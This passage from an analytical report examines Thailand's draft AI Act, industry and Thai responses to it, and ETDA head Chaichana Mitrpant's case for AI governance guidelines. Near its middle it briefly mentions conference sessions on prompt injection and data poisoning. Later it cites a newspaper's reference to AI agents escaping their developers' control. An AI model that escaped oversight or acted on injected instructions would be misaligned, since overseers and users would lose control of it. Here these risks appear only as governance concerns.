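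The government also has a legitimate interest here. Organisations at the 2025 hearing had raised concerns about Thailand's dependence on foreign AI, and a hospital that relies on servers abroad could lose its service because of a decision by a foreign company or government. Section 50's main weakness is its vagueness. BSA's fallback proposal, a published list of government uses with a direct link to national security, would fix that, although the list would probably not include hospital scans.

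A provincial hospital has little bargaining power against a global software company. The draft's mandatory contract terms would spare it from negotiating over security or the return of its data. But suppliers set their prices before they know which terms the committee will prescribe, and BSA worries that the rules could alter existing contracts. BSA notes that the European Union publishes model clauses that public buyers can adapt. But because those clauses are voluntary, a hospital could not insist on them if the supplier refused.

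BSA objects most strongly to section 62. It says that uncapped no-fault liability will deter investment, and that a cloud company should not be liable for how a customer uses its service. BSA would leave compensation to existing civil law, which is based on fault. That would be a serious loss for an injured patient in Khon Kaen, who has no access to the model or its training data and could hardly prove that an engineer in Germany had been careless. The company, by contrast, can test its product and insure against failures. BSA also argues that regulators can already order corrections and impose fines, but fines do not compensate the people who were harmed.

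The objection that section 62 treats low-risk and high-risk AI alike is only partly right. If liability requires a violation, providers of low-risk AI face less exposure because they have few rules to violate. BSA's objection to joint liability is stronger, because a hospital that followed every rule could have to pay for a foreign company's mistake. ETDA could keep no-fault liability for whoever broke the Act and exempt those who had complied.

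BSA also asks for a safe harbour for companies that follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, or at least for courts to treat compliance as evidence of due care. The safe harbour could leave a patient without compensation after a certified product failed. Treating compliance as evidence of due care would make little difference while liability does not depend on care.

Section 2 brings the main duties into force 180 days after the Act's publication, while the measures to promote AI start at once. BSA warns that the deadline may pass before the government has issued the decrees, guidelines and standards that the duties depend on, and asks for 12 to 18 months after those rules appear. The danger is smaller for high-risk AI, because nobody can break the high-risk rules before a decree designates a system. But if a decree took effect on the day of its publication, after the 180 days had run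 out, the tumour software would become high-risk without notice. A minimum notice period for each decree would solve this without delaying the rest of the Act.

### Thai responses

Thai reactions were less detailed than BSA's, and some did not address ETDA's text directly. On 27 August, two weeks after the hearing closed, a national human rights assembly discussed AI at an annual meeting devoted to discrimination and corruption. The Active's *สร้างระบบนิเวศ AI ที่เคารพสิทธิมนุษยชน* (2026) reports that the assembly planned to push for a draft AI Act that would help assess risks and determine who is responsible. BSA, by contrast, wanted to remove the main liability provision from ETDA's bill. The assembly probably meant the same bill, given the timing, though the name would fit any AI bill.

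Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was more cautious in PostToday's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026). He said in September that Thailand should start building a risk-based framework but need not hurry into a strict law like the EU's. He wanted it to first use existing law against immediate problems such as voice-cloning scams and discrimination in hiring, take a position on AI in digital trade talks, and review its rules regularly with companies, academics and civil society.

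Pachara considers Singapore a closer model for Thailand because it relies on practical guidelines that organisations can adapt. He shares BSA's concern about definitions, because one that is too broad would burden harmless systems and one that is too narrow would miss dangerous ones. He therefore wants the government to study the effects of a law before drafting it.

Pachara's approach works well for scams, because fraud is illegal whether or not the voice on the phone is real. It works less well for hiring, where a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision and so has no reason to complain. His proposal would be stronger if it included a duty to tell people when AI is used to judge them, which existing law could build on.

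He also suggested tying investment incentives for AI and data centres to training Thai workers and creating value in the country, with limits on energy and water use from the start. ETDA's bill ties incentives to good AI governance, which would do little for any of these aims.

### Where the bill stands

ETDA now has to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text. The ministry would then ask the cabinet to approve the bill in principle before it went through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann Asia estimates that the Act could take 6 to 24 months to pass and come into force. Six months looks optimistic, since the 180-day wait before the main duties apply would take up nearly all of it.

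By early December 2026, ETDA had apparently not published the results of the hearing or a revised bill, and there was no sign of a cabinet decision on the bill. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ 'ร่างกฎหมาย' 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) reported on 23 October that the cabinet had noted the progress of 39 draft Acts. The AI bill is unlikely to have been among those ready for parliament, because its hearing had ended only ten weeks earlier.

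ETDA's plans for 2027 do not suggest much urgency about the bill either. SpringNews' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026) lists the agency's four priorities as digital identity, AI governance, help for small businesses and the supervision of digital platforms. Under AI governance, ETDA plans impact assessments, risk tests and staff training, none of which requires a new Act.

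## Chaichana Mitrpant's public case for AI governance

Chaichana's public remarks on AI mostly concern work of this kind, which ETDA can do without a new Act. He accepts that Thailand also needs some law, but he talks far more about how organisations should govern their own AI than about his agency's bills. His fullest comments come from a Bangkok business seminar, which The Nation reported in January 2024, and from AI Governance Week, a conference ETDA held from 29 June to 3 July 2026.

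### One framework does not fit every sector

In his keynote on 29 June, Chaichana compared AI governance to a traditional Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it. He argued that organisations, industries and countries face different risks, so no single framework will work for all of them (GovInsider, *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*).

His colleagues make the same argument. Rojana Lamlert, who directs ETDA's AI Governance Center (AIGC), applied it to Thailand's neighbours a week earlier, in Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026). She said countries differ in their laws, infrastructure and technical ability, and should not have to copy one country's model.

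Sak Segkhoonthod, the ETDA adviser, described a four-tier approach to Leesa-nguansuk in June 2025. In the first tier, Thailand works with other countries and follows UNESCO's principles on AI ethics. In the second, sectoral regulators set policy for their own industries, and in the third, organisations put the rules into practice with guidelines and checklists. The draft principles of 2025 and the draft AI Act of 2026 also rely on sectoral regulators.

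The massage comparison works well for technical details. A credit-scoring model and a tumour scanner fail in different ways, so they need different tests. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what everybody should have to do. A rejected borrower and a misdiagnosed patient both have reason to want to know that software was involved, and the same rule requiring disclosure could apply in every industry.

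### From principles to tools

Chaichana also said in the keynote that the challenge had shifted from developing ethical principles to turning them into governance that works in practice. Most of that job falls to the AIGC, which began in 2022 as an advisory clinic. According to The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the clinic analysed the risks of individual AI projects and chose indicators of their good and bad effects, so that regulators could step in where the risk was high. Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* reports that many organisations asked the clinic whether they could legally and ethically use tools such as ChatGPT.

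ETDA has since written two general guidelines. One, for executives, covers how an organisation should manage AI as a whole. The other covers generative AI, and the ministry and ETDA issued it on 30 October 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*). BABL AI's *Thailand Unveils New Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Organizations* lists its five parts as basic concepts, benefits and limitations, risks, advice on applying the technology, and good governance.

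At the conference, Chaichana announced that the AIGC would become the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). In November 2026 PostToday described its four tasks as writing guidelines and tools, monitoring risks and laws, training people, and advising organisations. Rojana had described the AIGC's work in similar terms, so the change is mainly in emphasis and regional ambition. ETDA wants UNESCO to recognise the AIGPC as a Category 2 Center, an institute that works under UNESCO's auspices but is not part of it. ETDA expects the process to last until early 2028.

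The most concrete new tool is a Thai version of UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which was on the conference programme for 30 June. According to ETDA's account of the week, published on 21 July 2026, an organisation using the tool defines its goal, identifies the people affected, assesses the risks, puts safeguards in place before launch, names who is responsible and monitors the results.

If a bus company wanted cameras that detect tired drivers, for example, the assessment would have it consult both drivers and passengers, and it might learn that the software misreads people who wear glasses. The company could then test the cameras on its own staff, let a named manager overrule false alarms, and count those alarms after launch. Because the tool is voluntary, it helps companies that want to do the job properly but does little about those that skip the assessment.

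Other sessions covered red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Topics included prompt injection, where an attacker's instructions make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The conference drew more than 1,000 people in person and over 24,000 online. Thailand4's *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026) lists a session on "Draft AI Regulation v.4" in the programme for 2 July, which is probably why Tilleke & Gibbins give that day as the release date of the draft AI Act.

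ETDA also wants a training programme that began with 40 trainers to reach 3,000 executives by 2027. That seems feasible, at 75 executives for each original trainer, but attendance figures would not show whether the executives changed anything at work.

A 2024 survey gives some idea of the starting point. Bangkok Post's *Thailand in drive to promote AI ethics* reports that only 16.5% of Thai organisations had built AI ethics into their operations, while 17.8% had adopted AI. If both figures are shares of all the organisations surveyed, nearly as many had built in AI ethics as had adopted AI, which is a much better result than "only" suggests. The figures are also presumably self-reported.

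### Schools and the risks he names

Chaichana's most specific example of harm is a pupil who used generative AI to manipulate a classmate's image and then circulated it. GovInsider reports that ETDA responded with a pilot programme that trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and gave them a simplified version of the generative AI guideline. ETDA also adapted UNESCO's assessment into a playbook for schools, and brought teachers, parents and pupils together to identify the risks of using AI in schools. The pilot trained fewer than one teacher for every secondary school in the country.

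ETDA followed it with plans for a governance framework for the whole education sector. More than 100 people attended a July 2026 consultation that the agency ran with UNICEF Thailand, Silpakorn University and two state education bodies. Bangkokbiznews reports that Chaichana welcomed AI as a way to personalise learning and help teachers, but also raised concerns about personal data, opaque systems, biased algorithms, unequal access to the technology, and the rights of children, especially vulnerable ones.

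At the 2024 seminar, he said that AI on social media shows users one-sided opinions that match their own and shields them from rebuttals. The Nation also mentions economic disruption, threats to national security and calls from some developers for a pause in AI development, but it does not clearly attribute any of this to him. In August 2026, he told SpringNews that security and the handling of personal data mattered more as technology became part of almost every activity.

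Chaichana appears to have said little in public about the most advanced AI systems, or about the possibility that people could lose control of them. In June 2026 he mentioned AI's growing influence on "critical systems", but that concerns where organisations use AI more than how capable it is. PostToday's November article cites AI agents that escape their developer's control as a reason for governance, but the argument is the newspaper's own. ETDA's red teaming comes closest to the subject, but it mostly tests whether systems already in use can withstand an attack. This focus is understandable because ETDA works mainly with organisations that use AI, but it is unclear what Chaichana thinks Thailand should do about risks that begin in a foreign laboratory.

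### A mandatory guideline for state agencies

Chaichana wants to make the executives' guideline binding on the government. GovInsider, citing the Bangkok Post, quotes him as saying that approval would turn it "from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory framework" for all state agencies using AI. ETDA proposed to start enforcement within months.

The guideline has three components, according to Thairath Online's *DE Board Approves Stronger AI Governance* (2026). An agency would have to set up a governance structure, including an AI governance council with defined responsibilities. It would also need an AI strategy and a way to oversee its AI operations. PostToday adds that the strategy includes a plan for managing risks, and that oversight runs from the data an agency feeds into a system to what happens to the data when the service ends.

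If a welfare office used AI to check benefit applications, its council would decide who is accountable for the system. Its strategy would cover why the office uses AI for this task and what it will do if the software wrongly rejects people. Staff would then monitor the decisions and deal with the applicants' records when the office retires the system.

Using one framework for every agency doesn't quite fit the massage comparison. However, the guideline seems to prescribe the structure and leave the content to each agency, so a hospital and a tax office could have equally valid but very different strategies.

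To be approved, the guideline must go from a committee on digital development, chaired by the digital minister, to the national digital economy board (DE Board) for endorsement, and then to the cabinet. The committee passed it to the board on 30 June 2026. Thairath's headline says the DE Board approved the guideline that day, but the article describes only the committee's decision. Daily News' *“บอร์ดดิจิทัล”ไฟเขียว เสนอ"ไกด์ไลน์"คุมเอไอ* (2026) also reports that the committee agreed to put the guideline forward.

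On 26 August Bangkokbiznews reported that the DE Board was going ahead with a trial of the AI governance guideline in state agencies. The guideline is probably not yet binding, since this is only a trial and there was no sign by early December that the cabinet had approved it.

The government has missed this target before. In late 2024 ETDA planned to take the executives' guideline to the cabinet, and *Ins and outs of AI governance* reported that all government agencies would have to follow the country's AI guidelines from 2025. The requirement evidently did not take effect, since Chaichana was still calling the guideline voluntary in mid-2026.

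It is also unclear how binding a "mandatory framework" would be. Thairath writes more mildly that cabinet approval would let agencies know about the guideline and implement it. Published accounts mention no penalty for an agency that ignores it and no new rights for the people its AI affects. A cabinet decision would presumably work as an instruction within the government. The welfare office would then answer to its superiors if it had no council, but a rejected applicant could not demand compensation under the guideline. The guideline would still not cover private companies.

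### Guidance before law

Chaichana's main argument for caution, which he made at the 2024 seminar, was that rushing to regulate at the wrong moment could "abort the technology before it is born". He admitted that Thai authorities lacked experience with AI and said they had decided mainly to monitor the rules of developed countries. ETDA had held a hearing on its own promotion bill only months earlier, so he was probably opposing early control rather than all AI laws.

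Chaichana took a middle position on strictness. He said self-regulation is enough in some cases but may be inadequate in others and require a law. In May 2024 he told Tempati (2024), in *Thai AI law to be fair to businesses and public*, that regulation should be fair to both. By June 2026 he was arguing that governance helps innovation because it builds trust. The digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, went further when he opened the conference, calling trust a national competitive advantage and arguing that it leads people to adopt AI.

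Sak has made a more detailed case for waiting. He told MLex that Thailand had been close to a law focused on regulation but had changed its mind after tools such as ChatGPT showed how useful AI could be. In late 2024 he told the Bangkok Post that the technology was changing quickly and that too much regulation could disrupt the ecosystem.

The fear of aborting the technology is only partly convincing, since foreign companies build most of the leading models and would continue whatever Thailand decided. A bad law could still hurt Thai start-ups or keep some products out of the country. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, the legal scholars behind the 2022 decree, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and wanted the state to assess risks early. Chaichana's point about inexperience is also weaker now than it was in 2024, since ETDA's centre has spent four years advising organisations.

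Another objection is that a voluntary guideline gives an injured person nothing to enforce. The Bangkok Post responds in its article on the late 2024 guidelines that existing laws on personal data, intellectual property and computer crime already support liability for harms such as privacy violations.

How well this reply works depends on the harm. In the school case, the victim knows what happened and who did it, and the Computer Crime Act probably covers the doctored image. Training teachers may also prevent another incident. The welfare applicant is worse off because they may never learn that software assessed their claim.

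A court might treat a voluntary guideline as evidence of what a careful agency would have done, but only if the applicant discovered the error and brought a case. The rights to notice and explanation that ETDA considered in 2025 would have gone further than a guideline. By then, Sak had changed his emphasis, telling Leesa-nguansuk that Thailand needed an AI law to deal with the technology's effects.

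ETDA's 2026 bill goes even further to help injured people by imposing strict liability for damage. Chaichana does not seem to have explained publicly why ETDA chose such a strict rule after warning against rushing into regulation.
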